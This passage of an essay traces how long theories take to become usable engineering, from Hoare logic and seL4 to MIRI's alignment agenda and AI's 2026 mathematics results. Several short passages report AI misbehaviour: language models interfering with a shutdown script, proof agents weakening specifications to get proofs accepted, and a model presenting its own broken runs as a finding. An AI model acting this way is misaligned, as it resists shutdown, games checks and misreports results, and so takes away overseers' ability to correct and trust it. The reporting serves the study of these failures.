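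There is good evidence that von Neumann knew and admired Turing's paper, but much less that the design depended on it. Frankel was writing almost 30 years later. The theory may have done more to help people recognise how general such machines were. Anyone who had understood the universal machine would have expected one design to suit both differential equations and a department store's bills, but as late as 1956 Howard Aiken, who had designed several large computers, said that would be an amazing coincidence.

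Without Turing, stored-program computers would probably have arrived at about the same time. The builders were mostly waiting for a memory that was large, fast and cheap enough, and they got it by adapting devices from wartime radar. The 12 years between Turing's paper and the first machine therefore aren't a good measure of how long it takes to turn theory into engineering.

### Program verification

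In 1969 the British computer scientist Tony Hoare published a logic for proving that programs do what they should, building on work by Robert Floyd. Hoare wanted to make ordinary software more reliable, but he expected proofs to remain rare until people had much more powerful techniques for writing them. This case also satisfies the inclusion rule, because he named both the engineering goal and the advance it required.

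Hoare's basic statement has the form

{P} S {Q},

which means that if P is true before the program S runs, and S finishes, then Q will be true afterwards. For example, {x = 4} x := x + 1 {x = 5} says that adding 1 to 4 gives 5. Loops are harder because they may repeat any number of times. The solution is to find an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after each repetition. Suppose a program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, with i as the last number added and s as the running total. The invariant is s = i(i + 1)/2. It is true at the start, when both are 0, and each addition keeps it true. When the loop stops at i = n, it follows that s = n(n + 1)/2, which is the correct total.

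By the mid-1990s, programmers had formally verified very little software, yet most programs worked better than pessimists had predicted. Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, credited careful management, heavy testing, years of fixing bugs, and deliberate over-engineering. In an analysis he cited, software errors explained only ten or so of several thousand deaths linked to dependence on computers. He still thought the theory had been useful, because it had influenced how people design programming languages and organise code. Data types, for instance, let a compiler reject many mistakes. Hoare put the gap between research and practice at about 20 years and considered this healthy, since a company that adopts unfinished research risks failing along with it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that the later stage of scaling up software typically takes another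 20 years or more.

Researchers eventually verified software that people could use. The main landmarks were CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language, in 2005, and seL4, a small operating system kernel, in 2009. A kernel is the central program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart. The seL4 team wrote about 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. The proof took about 20 person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, estimates that the whole project took 25 person-years, but thinks it could repeat it in under 10 because so much of the effort went into new research and tools.

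Few engineers adopted formal methods, the field's name for such mathematical techniques. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) recalls a fellow student saying that nobody would ever use them. Donaldson never fully left the field, but from around 2014 worked mainly on software testing, especially fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see what breaks. Fuzzing guarantees nothing, but it quickly found bugs in programs with millions of lines of code. Proofs were slow to write and change. When the seL4 team added one feature to the kernel, they needed about a person-year to verify the kernel again.

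AI has greatly reduced this labour. Paraskevopoulou used an AI agent to write a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in four days, and had spent several months on a comparable proof by hand. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), a proof of about 2,000 lines cost about $140 in model use, or 7 cents a line. Two larger projects followed in the second half of 2026:

| Software | Year | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Effort |
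|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, a kernel | 2009 | 8,700 | 200,000 | About 20 person-years |
| xv6, a teaching kernel | 2026 | 6,657 | 1.6 million | 102 days, two researchers with AI agents |
| SafeJIT, a small JavaScript engine | 2026 | About 6,500 | 485,000 | Four weeks, one researcher with AI agents |

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) spent less than $3,000 on AI subscriptions, plus server costs, for the xv6 work in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. The work took less than one person-year, even if both of them worked on it every day. They found 11 bugs in the kernel, and when its code changed, the AI agents typically needed about 35 minutes to update the proofs. In *SafeJIT*, Ebner (2026) reports that 68 of about 180 prompts were some version of "Excellent work, please continue!"

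AI systems can also prove many of the theorems in the original seL4 proof. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that their model proved 52 percent of a sample. The best earlier result they cite was 27 percent of a smaller sample, using GPT-4, a much larger model. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports up to 78 percent on another seL4 benchmark.

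These comparisons have limits. The SafeJIT proof shows that the program doesn't crash on any input, but not that it gives correct answers. The xv6 proof doesn't show that the kernel keeps making progress, or that one program can't spy on another. Both projects also relied on decades of theory. Ebner's most important intervention was to notice on the fifth day that the agents weren't using separation logic, an extension of Hoare's logic from around 2000 that lets people reason about one part of memory at a time. The agents then had to convert about 28,000 lines of proof to it.

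People still have to decide what to prove. A proof checker will reject a faulty proof, but as Donaldson points out, it can't catch a mistake in the specification, the statement of what the program should do. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) found that agents tend to weaken the specification or add unsound assumptions if doing so gets a proof accepted. In SafeJIT, an agent also wrote the operating system model that the theorem depends on, and this model contained two errors that the proof checker could not detect. Ebner found them by asking a different agent to attack the claim.

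Verification took 36 to 40 years to get from a usable theory to its first substantial products, and most programmers still don't use it. Much of that delay came from the effort of writing proofs, which AI has now reduced. This is encouraging for theories already precise enough for a computer to check, but it isn't evidence of how quickly AI could help with a problem that nobody has yet stated precisely.

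### How often was missing knowledge the bottleneck?

Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, looked at a much larger set of cases. Potter asked the AI model Claude when each invention on a list could first have appeared. One date was the earliest at which it was plausible, and a later one was when it would have been straightforward. The blog (Roughly) Daily gives the main results for the 166 inventions that Claude could date:

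| Gap before the invention appeared | Number of inventions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years or less after it became plausible | 107 | 64% |
| 50 years or less after it became straightforward | 150 | 90% |
| More than 100 years on average after it became plausible | 30 | 18% |

The gaps have narrowed. All 60 inventions from after 1900 appeared within 50 years of becoming straightforward, and three-quarters within 10. The gaps were longest for medical inventions and shortest for electronic ones.

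Potter also asked whether the last obstacle to each invention was scientific or technological. For the transistor it was scientific, because engineers needed the quantum theory of how electrons behave in solids. For the jet engine it was technological, because they needed better compressors and steels that could withstand great heat. It was also technological for the aeroplane, which needed a light enough engine, not a theory of flight. The last obstacle was technological far more often than scientific, both on the whole list and after 1900.

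This is fairly weak evidence against assuming that a new technology needs a new theory. The dates are an AI model's estimates, as Potter acknowledges, and may be biased toward the actual invention dates in its training data. The obstacles also depend on each other, since removing enough technological ones would eventually expose a scientific one. And the list includes only things that were eventually invented, so it leaves out any that are still held up by missing knowledge.

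The short gaps also exclude most of the time spent on theory. Potter treats Heinrich Hertz's demonstration of electromagnetic waves as removing the last scientific obstacle to radio, so the gap for radio doesn't include the decades of work that led from Michael Faraday to Hertz.

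## The record of alignment theory since 2014

Alignment theory is now old enough to record in the same way as the historical cases, although most of its programmes are unfinished. MIRI's record is the longest. It belongs in a fair sample because MIRI said at the start that theory had to come first and what the theory was for.

### MIRI's 2014 agenda

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying good goals formally, and making sure the agent would help its programmers correct their mistakes. They argued that testing could not settle whether a smarter-than-human system was safe, because it might find strategies that no programmer had imagined. Their example was an evolutionary algorithm, set to design an oscillator, whose solution used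 the tracks on a circuit board as a makeshift radio to pick up oscillating signals from nearby computers.

They conceded that "in many cases, application has preceded theory", but claimed that some theory must come first when mistakes can cost lives. They gave no date for finishing. They expected progress soon on the problems they had chosen but were less sure that anyone could fully solve them.

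Soares (2015) took questions online the following June and named five open problems:

- How should a reasoner assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not had time to check?
- Given a model of the world and a measure of how good each outcome is, which available action is best?
- How can an agent learn about a world that it is itself part of?
- If a goal refers to diamonds and the agent's model of the world is written in the language of quantum physics, how can the agent find the diamonds in the model?
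- How can an agent predict the behaviour of one that is smarter than itself?

In mid-2015, Soares said he would be "thrilled" by serious progress on any of five problems within five years. At a session in October 2016 (MIRI 2016), he counted logical induction, a new result, as serious progress on two of them, and maybe three. By that count, the forecast came true in about 15 months. But Soares was judging his own forecast, and serious progress on a problem is a much lower standard than solving it.

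### What logical induction proves

Ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so an ideal reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Real reasoners have to guess until they have done the calculation.

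*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities for mathematical statements as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30 percent. Each day a slow theorem-prover proves more statements, and the reasoner changes its prices. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can work out reasonably quickly could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

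This one condition has many consequences, and most of the proofs describe a trader who would get rich if the consequence failed. Suppose a statement's price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever. A trader could make at least 20 cents a share each time by buying low and selling high, so the price must eventually settle. Or suppose shares in claims that some distant digit of π is a 7 kept selling for 5 cents. About one share in ten would pay a dollar, for an average profit of 5 cents a share, so the price must approach 10 cents if there is no quick way to predict the digits.

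The same method shows that a logical inductor never becomes certain that a statement is false unless someone can refute it. If the price sank to zero anyway, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, and so on, and own any number of shares for at most a dollar in total. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues also point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), their shorter presentation of the result, that logical inductors learn to trust their own reasoning. This is relevant to the fifth problem on Soares's list, since an agent may become smarter in the future.

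It was not obvious that anything could meet the condition, so Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that does. Each day it goes through three steps:

1. It limits how much each trading strategy can lose.
2. It combines the strategies into one large portfolio, giving smaller weights to those further down its list. If any one strategy could make unlimited profits, so could the portfolio.
3. It searches for prices at which the portfolio gains almost nothing that day, whichever statements turn out to be true. The limit is 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n.

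The portfolio's total gain can never exceed one dollar (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …), so no strategy can make unlimited profits.

### Why nobody runs it

Garrabrant and colleagues called their own account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm's third step is a brute-force search that tries one set of prices after another and checks each against every combination of true and false for the statements being traded. For 100 statements there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰.

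Even with a faster logical inductor, nobody could calculate how long to wait for good answers. Suppose we could calculate, for any provable statement, a day after which its price would stay above 90 cents, another after which it would stay above 99 cents, and so on. The price of an unprovable statement never settles at $1, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. We could then find out whether any given statement was provable by waiting for either a proof or a missed deadline. Turing and Church showed in 1936 that no general procedure can do this. Logical inductors also don't decide which questions are worth thinking about, which any practical reasoner has to do.

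Outsiders' opinions of MIRI's work on logical induction were mixed. At the 2016 session, MIRI's Rob Bensinger reported that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered the paper important, but that reviewers for Open Philanthropy had been unimpressed by the preliminary results behind it. Open Philanthropy's advisers also doubted that logical uncertainty was likely to matter for safety. A critic in *Is the logical induction result going to be published/presented at a conference?* found it worrying that Open Philanthropy had commissioned academic reviews, had someone spend a hundred hours on MIRI, and still wasn't convinced. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $3.75 million in 2017, partly because a leading machine-learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favourably.

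Other theorists have built on the result. For instance, *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of its field and uses it as a starting point for studying bets on statements that nobody can settle. But no deployed AI system is known to use it.

### From new foundations to policy

*New paper* (2016) announced that MIRI would spend about half of its research time on a second agenda, which concerned systems built by machine learning. Early in 2017 MIRI shifted much of its effort again, this time to finding new foundations that would let developers build alignable AI without gradient descent. It kept most of this work private, so outsiders can't judge how far the work got.

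In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying idea. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* reported less concrete progress than expected and said MIRI was looking for approaches with better odds.

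"Largely failed" referred to the 2017 project, though people sometimes quote it as a verdict on agent foundations. MIRI kept its agent foundations team the same size in 2021 and 2022 but did not try to expand it. MIRI (2020) counted two new theories among the public research it found most interesting that year. One was Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way to describe how a situation divides into an agent and its environment. The other was infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. It is meant for agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to be exactly right, which bears on the third of Soares's problems.

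The larger change came in 2023, when Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, explained that MIRI thought it very unlikely that the alignment field could progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI would continue some research, but its first priority would be an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In a poll that autumn, its researchers' median estimate was that AGI would arrive in 9 years, or about 2032. MIRI had in effect concluded that developing the theory and turning it into usable engineering would take longer than that. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, disagreed and wanted to keep a substantial focus on research, with more experiments. In 2024 MIRI parted with its agent foundations team, and by late 2025 it supported only a small amount of technical alignment work.

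The 2017 project therefore counts in a sample as "abandoned" after about four years. The 2014 agenda is harder to classify because MIRI has largely given it up while others still work on its problems, but "unfinished after 12 years" seems fair.

### Heuristic arguments

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. Its theorists want to explain a neural network's behaviour in a form that lets a computer predict rare failures. They doubt that anyone can write full proofs about large networks, so in 2022 Christiano and two colleagues proposed a substitute called a heuristic argument. Such an argument treats quantities as independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise.

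Suppose a model does something catastrophic only if features A and B are both active, and each is active on one input in 1,000. If the features are treated as independent, the first estimate of the failure rate is one in a million. If someone then shows that the same phrase activates both, the estimate rises towards one in 1,000. At the lower rate, a tester who tried 10,000 random inputs would probably see no failures, and so would learn little from testing alone about how rare failures are.

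In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often small language models with up to four layers would produce particular unlikely words. Methods that extrapolated from the models' internal activity, in the spirit of heuristic arguments, beat random sampling. But a more conventional method, which searches for inputs that make the word more likely, did better than both.

ARC has since concentrated on the narrower goal of predicting a network's average output from its structure, at least as accurately as running the network on many random inputs would with the same amount of computation. In January 2026 it published a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters (adjustable numbers) as a challenge, because its researchers could not fully explain some of them. Leading language models have many billions of parameters, so the method is still far from working on them.

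### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth hopes to show that different minds will tend to form the same concepts, so that human ideas such as "tree" or "person" correspond to something we could find inside an AI. His central mathematical object is the natural latent, and the bias of a coin tossed 1,000 times is an example. Once you know the bias, seeing one toss doesn't help you predict another, and you can estimate the bias well from either half of the tosses. A quantity with both properties, at least approximately, is a natural latent.

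In 2025 Wentworth and David Lorell published a paper on when natural latents carry over from one agent's model to another's. Roughly, suppose two agents make the same predictions and the first agent's model contains a natural latent. Then any quantity in the second agent's model that explains all the connections between the observations must contain the same information. This would be very useful if the concepts people care about turned out to be natural latents in real AI systems, but the theorem doesn't establish whether they are.

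In 2021 Wentworth gave the whole plan a better than even chance of working in time. A year later, Wentworth noted that theory was going faster than expected and practice slower, and that this could mean the theory was losing touch with reality, though the gap was still small. By 2024 Wentworth was trying to "speedrun" the gap by working towards a product that people could use, but the attempt failed. This was one of the few direct tests that any of these theorists had set themselves, though one failed product isn't strong evidence against a theory.

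### Singular learning theory

The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe had developed singular learning theory by 2009, well before anyone applied it to alignment, so its maturity at start was much higher. It describes how a learner trades accuracy against complexity. For a learner that follows Bayes' rule, each region of possible solutions has a score of roughly

score = nL + λ log n,

where n is the number of training examples, L is the average error and λ, the learning coefficient, measures complexity. The learner favours the region with the lowest score. In classical statistics λ is half the number of parameters, but in neural networks it can be far smaller, because many different settings of the parameters produce the same behaviour.

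Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.11 and a λ of 10, while a more accurate one has an error of 0.10 and a λ of 100. With 10,000 examples, the simple solution scores about 1,190 and the accurate one about 1,920, so the theory favours the simple one, because lower scores are better. Above about 104,000 examples, it favours the accurate one. The theory predicts that a learner may switch solutions quite suddenly as it gets more data, which matters for safety if a dangerous ability could appear this way.

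Timaeus, a research group founded in 2023, estimates λ in real networks. Its researchers found that as a small language model trained, changes in λ coincided with stages in what it learned, such as common word pairs and later repeated patterns. In 2025 they extended related methods, which trace a model's behaviour back to its training data, to models with billions of parameters. But engineers train networks by gradient descent, and it is still unclear how far a theory of Bayesian learners applies to networks trained this way.

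### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, with £59 million in funding and David Dalrymple as director. Under the plan, experts would use AI to help them write a mathematical model of a system, such as an electricity grid, and a specification of what must not happen to it. An AI would then propose a way to run the system and supply a proof that the chance of violating the specification was below some limit. A simple program that people could trust would check the proof before anyone put the proposal into use.

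ARIA divided the work into mathematical tools, AI systems that could use them, and trial applications. By the end of 2025 it had shifted its focus from developing special AI systems to the tools, because commercial models were quickly getting better at mathematics. The programme has a definite product and can draw on decades of work on program verification. It also shares that field's main weakness, which is that a proof about a model of the grid protects the real grid only if the model is accurate.

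| Programme | Began | Maturity at start | Date or forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2014 agenda | 2014 | Low | Serious progress on one of five problems by 2020 | Unfinished, with little work left at MIRI |
| MIRI's 2017 project | 2017 | Low | None published | Abandoned in 2020 |
| Natural abstractions | About 2020 | Low | Better than even chance of working in time | Unfinished |
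| Heuristic arguments | 2022 | Low | None | Unfinished, tested on small networks |
| Singular learning theory for alignment | 2023 | Partial | None | Unfinished, in use as a research tool |
| Safeguarded AI | 2024 | Partial | Trial applications within the programme | Unfinished, with changed priorities |

No AI company is known to rely on any of these theories to align a system it has released. The best-known alignment method that companies use came from experiments. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, trained simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips looked better. OpenAI used the same idea to train ChatGPT, which it released about five years later, in 2022. Theorists reply that this method was never meant to control a system smarter than the people judging it, and that it helped make AI commercially attractive, which may have shortened the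 time left for theory.

### Is there a bridge to real systems?

David Manheim, who co-wrote the review of the four arguments for agent foundations, also runs a nonprofit that supports mathematical safety research. In 2023, after Yudkowsky said that too little time was left for agent foundations to make much difference, Manheim replied that the conclusion was premature.

Manheim's first point, that many AI safety experiments investigate problems theorists identified years earlier, is partly true. The 2014 agenda includes the "shutdown problem", which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button but has no incentive to cause or prevent the button press. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, tested whether language models would interfere with a script that was about to shut them down, and some did. The theorists had described the danger a decade before anyone could observe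 it, but they hadn't found a satisfactory solution, so their work had the incidental kind of usefulness and fell short of usable engineering.

Manheim also argued that AGI might take longer than people feared, and that aligning the first AGI would not end the problem. Regulation and human oversight might keep roughly human-level systems in check for a decade or two, though probably not systems far beyond human ability, and mathematicians could use those years. Money was available for their work, and many of them would not have been as good at experiments with language models. Manheim agreed that their work was unlikely to lead directly to safety within a few years, so the disagreement with MIRI was mostly about how much time there would be. If MIRI's campaign for a halt succeeded, it would strengthen Manheim's case.

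Manheim thought this research carried little risk of speeding up AI. One reader was less sure and had kept several ideas private for over a year because they seemed useful for building more capable systems.

Altair, whose essay on agent foundations started the debate about forgotten failures, published a rough timetable in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, using a PhD programme as the reference class. Altair started in 2022, expected to have something worth writing up as a paper by the end of the third year, and hoped for a substantial body of results, even if negative, by the end of the sixth, in December 2027. In August 2025 Altair still had no theory to test and would not have been surprised to need a few more years.

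That is a normal pace for pure research. But a PhD student only has to produce something new, and most theses never reach an engineer, so the comparison helps predict when to expect a publication but is little help in predicting when to expect a working method. A reader of the agenda also worried about how anyone would know whether they were making real progress. Altair seems aware of the odds, and wrote that one more person would do more good by helping to slow AI down than by joining agent foundations. Altair works on theory because it suits Altair's own talents.

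The anonymous critic from the same debate thinks the theory has no connection to practical engineering. In the critic's view, theorists settled on their models of agents before deep learning became dominant, and those models leave out the architecture, training data and software tools of the systems that companies build. One early contributor to the field has come to a similar opinion, and describes the field as very enjoyable mathematics and philosophy with little connection to today's AI.

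The criticism fits MIRI's 2014 agenda better than the newer programmes. ARC and Timaeus start from trained networks, so their ideas can fail a test within months, as ARC's partly did in 2024. Nobody could have run a comparable test of logical induction, because its guarantees apply only in the long run and nobody can say how long that is.

### What twelve years can show

We should expect slow progress if these problems resemble famous conjectures. The two studies of conjectures estimated half-lives of 69 and 117 years. If Soares's five problems were similar to those conjectures and independent, all five would have a 55 percent chance of still being open after 12 years on the first estimate and a 70 percent chance on the second. The lack of a complete solution is therefore only weak evidence against the agenda. The effort was also small. In 2016 MIRI hoped to expand its research team to 13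 to 17 people, while Japan's Fifth Generation project had around 100.

The record does count against the idea that the theory would come quickly. Suppose that in 2014 we had thought three possibilities equally likely: a usable theory would take 10 years on average, or 100 years on average, or would never arrive. Suppose also that, in the first two cases, the chance of success was the same every year. We can then update on twelve years without one:

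| Possibility | Probability in 2014 | Chance of no usable theory after 12 years | Probability in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years on average | 33% | 30% | 14% |
| 100 years on average | 33% | 89% | 41% |
| Never | 33% | 100% | 46% |

The last column sums to slightly more than 100 percent because of rounding. The quick possibility has lost more than half its probability, but twelve years have done little to distinguish a slow programme from a hopeless one. Someone who began with more confidence in theory would end with more, but would find those two almost as hard to tell apart. The difference between them hardly matters to a group with a deadline in the 2030s.

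The newer programmes have run for only two to six years, which is too short to show much. They also share people and ideas with MIRI and with one another, so they aren't six independent attempts.

Logical induction has had more time. It reached its tenth anniversary in September 2026, which is longer than Project Hindsight's nine-year median and about the age at which untested medical findings became unlikely to get a trial. Mathematics often takes longer, as Gallager's error-correcting codes did. But those codes needed faster computers, whereas the logical induction algorithm needs a new idea, because it has to check 10³⁰ combinations for every set of prices.

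## Whether more researchers or AI systems shorten the delay

The cases so far record how many years each programme took, but programmes also differ in how many people worked on them. A problem that a dozen theorists have failed to solve in twelve years might take a thousand theorists, or many AI systems, much less time. That depends on how far the work can be divided and whether anyone has stated the problem precisely enough for an AI to work on it.

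### Effort in person-years

Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, once posted a diagram of how hard alignment might be, with a scale labeled trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates how many person-years of work the middle three labels represent. For steam engines it counts only work on safety, because people had effective engines long before they had safe ones.

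| Effort | Period | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP, still unsolved | 1971–2026 | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety and alignment, unfinished | 2001–2026 | 3,600–27,000 |

These are rough estimates, and language models produced most of them. The author asked Claude for the historical figures and both Claude and ChatGPT about alignment. One of Claude's answers was 5,300 to 8,700 person-years and one of ChatGPT's was 12,000 to 26,000, and the author could find no clear reason for the difference. Most of the steam figure is 10,000 to 20,000 person-years of boiler inspection, but the accompanying note gives 500 to 1,500 inspectors over 45 years, which would be at least 22,500 person-years. The post also treats steam engines as fairly safe by 1900, although boiler explosions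 were still common in 1910. The table is reliable enough to show that Apollo took about a hundred times more work than the others, but not to rank the others.

The breakdown suggests that theory needs few people. Thermodynamics accounts for about 4 percent of the total effort on steam, and the rocket pioneers and theorists who worked before 1945 account for about 0.01 percent of the total effort on Apollo. Most of the effort went into testing, building and inspecting, which governments and companies can speed up by hiring.

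The author guesses that alignment will take more work than steam safety but probably less than Apollo, and that it is 10 to 20 percent done. The middle of the estimated range for work so far is about 10,000 person-years, which would leave 40,000 to 90,000. Finishing in ten years would take an average of 4,000 to 9,000 full-time researchers. The author assumes a deadline 5 to 20 years away, thinks the field is not on track to meet it, and wants the field's growth rate to more than double.

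That calculation makes sense only if hiring more people gets the work done sooner. The post's author acknowledges that it might not. P versus NP may need no more work than steam safety did, yet it ranks higher on Olah's scale because so few people can contribute to it. Alignment is like P versus NP if most current safety work will be useless for superhuman systems and if success requires some abstract idea that hardly anyone is looking for. The author doubts both and expects alignment to be more like air safety, where engineers add one precaution after another. People who favour agent foundations tend to believe both, so they have little reason to be reassured by the person-year figures.

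### Serial and parallel work

Soares has argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each new researcher with enough vision to lead a programme starts their own. He doesn't see how Yudkowsky's work and Christiano's speed each other up, and thinks Wentworth's arrival did little for either. He has tried and failed several times to get leading researchers to pursue one direction together. He thinks one leader with collaborators and good support might go about twice as fast.

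Some work is serial, meaning that each step needs the result of the one before. Other work is parallel, so people can divide it among themselves. If a project has S years of serial work and P person-years of parallel work, then n researchers need

total time = S + P / n.

Suppose a project requires 10 years of work that must be done in sequence and 40 researcher-years of work that can be divided among people. One researcher would need 50 years, four would need 20, and 40 would need 11. No number of researchers could finish in less than 10.

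In a starker example, Soares supposes that every leader's approach would succeed, but only after 30 years of study. The answer would then arrive 30 years after the first leader began, no matter how many others joined. He grants that real approaches take different amounts of time, so more people help at least a little.

More researchers or AI systems could shorten the delay quite a lot if some approaches take much longer than others. Suppose each approach is equally likely to take any time from 10 to 50 years, nobody can tell in advance which will be short, and work on all of them starts at once. On average, a single approach would take 30 years, the fastest of four would take 18, and the fastest of nine would take 14. So it makes sense to fund several independent programmes even if they never help one another, but each extra one saves less time than the last.

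Unlike hiring, AI could shorten the serial steps themselves. If eight of the ten serial years in the first example are spent thinking, and an AI thinks ten times as fast, those eight years shrink to less than ten months. The other two years, perhaps spent waiting for experiments or for people to understand the results, stay the same.

### What AI has done in mathematics

Until 2026 there was little evidence that AI could shorten the delay for hard theoretical problems. In early December djbinder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often research papers mention them, then checked which were solved. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months. That was more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, and the most in any earlier year was four. At the rates researchers estimated from older conjectures, we would have expected less than one in those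 six months.

Ranking problems by how much people discuss them is fairer than collecting announcements, because it also counts the 68 that remain open. djbinder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which sometimes takes only a long search. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

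OpenAI released the largest single batch of results in October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 open problems and produced 372 results. Of these, 63 percent were full solutions, so the model fully solved about 6 percent of the problems. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000. The 6 percent figure is the relevant one for someone who needs a particular theorem, but it may already be out of date. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers.

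*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the October results in theoretical computer science, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is about a kind of puzzle in which each variable takes one of many colours, and each rule links two variables so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If all the rules are compatible, you can solve the puzzle easily by trying each colour for one variable and following the rules to the rest. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that a few conflicts make it extremely hard. He proposed that, with enough colours, no efficient program can tell a puzzle in which 99 percent of the rules can hold at once from one in which at most 1 percent can, unless P equals NP. Computer scientists had worked on the conjecture for 24 years, and its proof implies that, for many practical optimisation problems, the approximate methods we already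 have are the best that any efficient program can guarantee.

The same list includes a result on multiplying large matrices, which are tables of numbers. The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^ω. Researchers lowered the best proven upper bound on ω from 2.3755 in 1990 to 2.3713 in 2024. In August 2026, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) listed this record among those that showed no sign of speeding up. By October, OpenAI's model had lowered the bound to 2.25, a fall nearly 30 times as large as the one from 1990 to 2024.

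None of this had yet shortened the time from theory to application. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expected some eventually, once mathematicians had understood the new ideas. He also noted that people could instead leave the understanding and the applications to AI.

AI systems may produce proofs well before people understand them. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that the Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". We now know that the hypothesis is true but not why. An engineer can rely on such a theorem without understanding its proof, but MIRI wanted deconfusion, which a proof that nobody can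 follow doesn't provide.

### When the statement itself is missing

A mathematician can give an AI a conjecture and verify the answer with a proof checker, but alignment theorists often have no conjecture to give it. Soares's five problems from 2015 are questions in ordinary English, and much of the work is deciding how to state them precisely.

Even mathematicians sometimes have to pin down what a problem says before trying to solve it. Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, some of them ambiguous, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each before listing it online (Quanta Magazine, 2026). People also have to check that the statement in the proof checker matches the original problem. About 42 percent of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof, but Leech and colleagues noted a few days later that nobody had yet made that check.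 The same check can't be done for alignment, because there is no original statement to compare with.

AI could help with logical induction by looking for a much faster algorithm. But no algorithm can have all of logical induction's guarantees and also make it possible to calculate how long they take to apply, so a practical version would need a weaker definition. Someone would have to decide which guarantees a safe AI system can do without, and AI might not help with that decision because a proof checker can't evaluate it.

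*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Empirical research tests how things relate to one another once we know what we are aiming for. Conceptual research works out what to aim for and how to measure it. Direct alignment work makes a particular system better aligned. Cotton-Barratt thinks empirical research is the most obvious fit for current AI. Designing the tests is often the hardest part of empirical research today, but Cotton-Barratt counts it as conceptual work, partly because AI could easily come to automate the rest of empirical research without automating test design.

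AI systems are already good at empirical research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults in language models to fix, such as deception and flattery, each with a public test. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them out. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and these methods also worked on larger models. But the agents could measure their progress after every attempt. Chen and colleagues contrast this with hard-to-supervise tasks that have no objective test, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows.

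Research without a clear measure of success has gone less well. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, tries models on its own work and grades them as it would an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. They did better on well-defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of its runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

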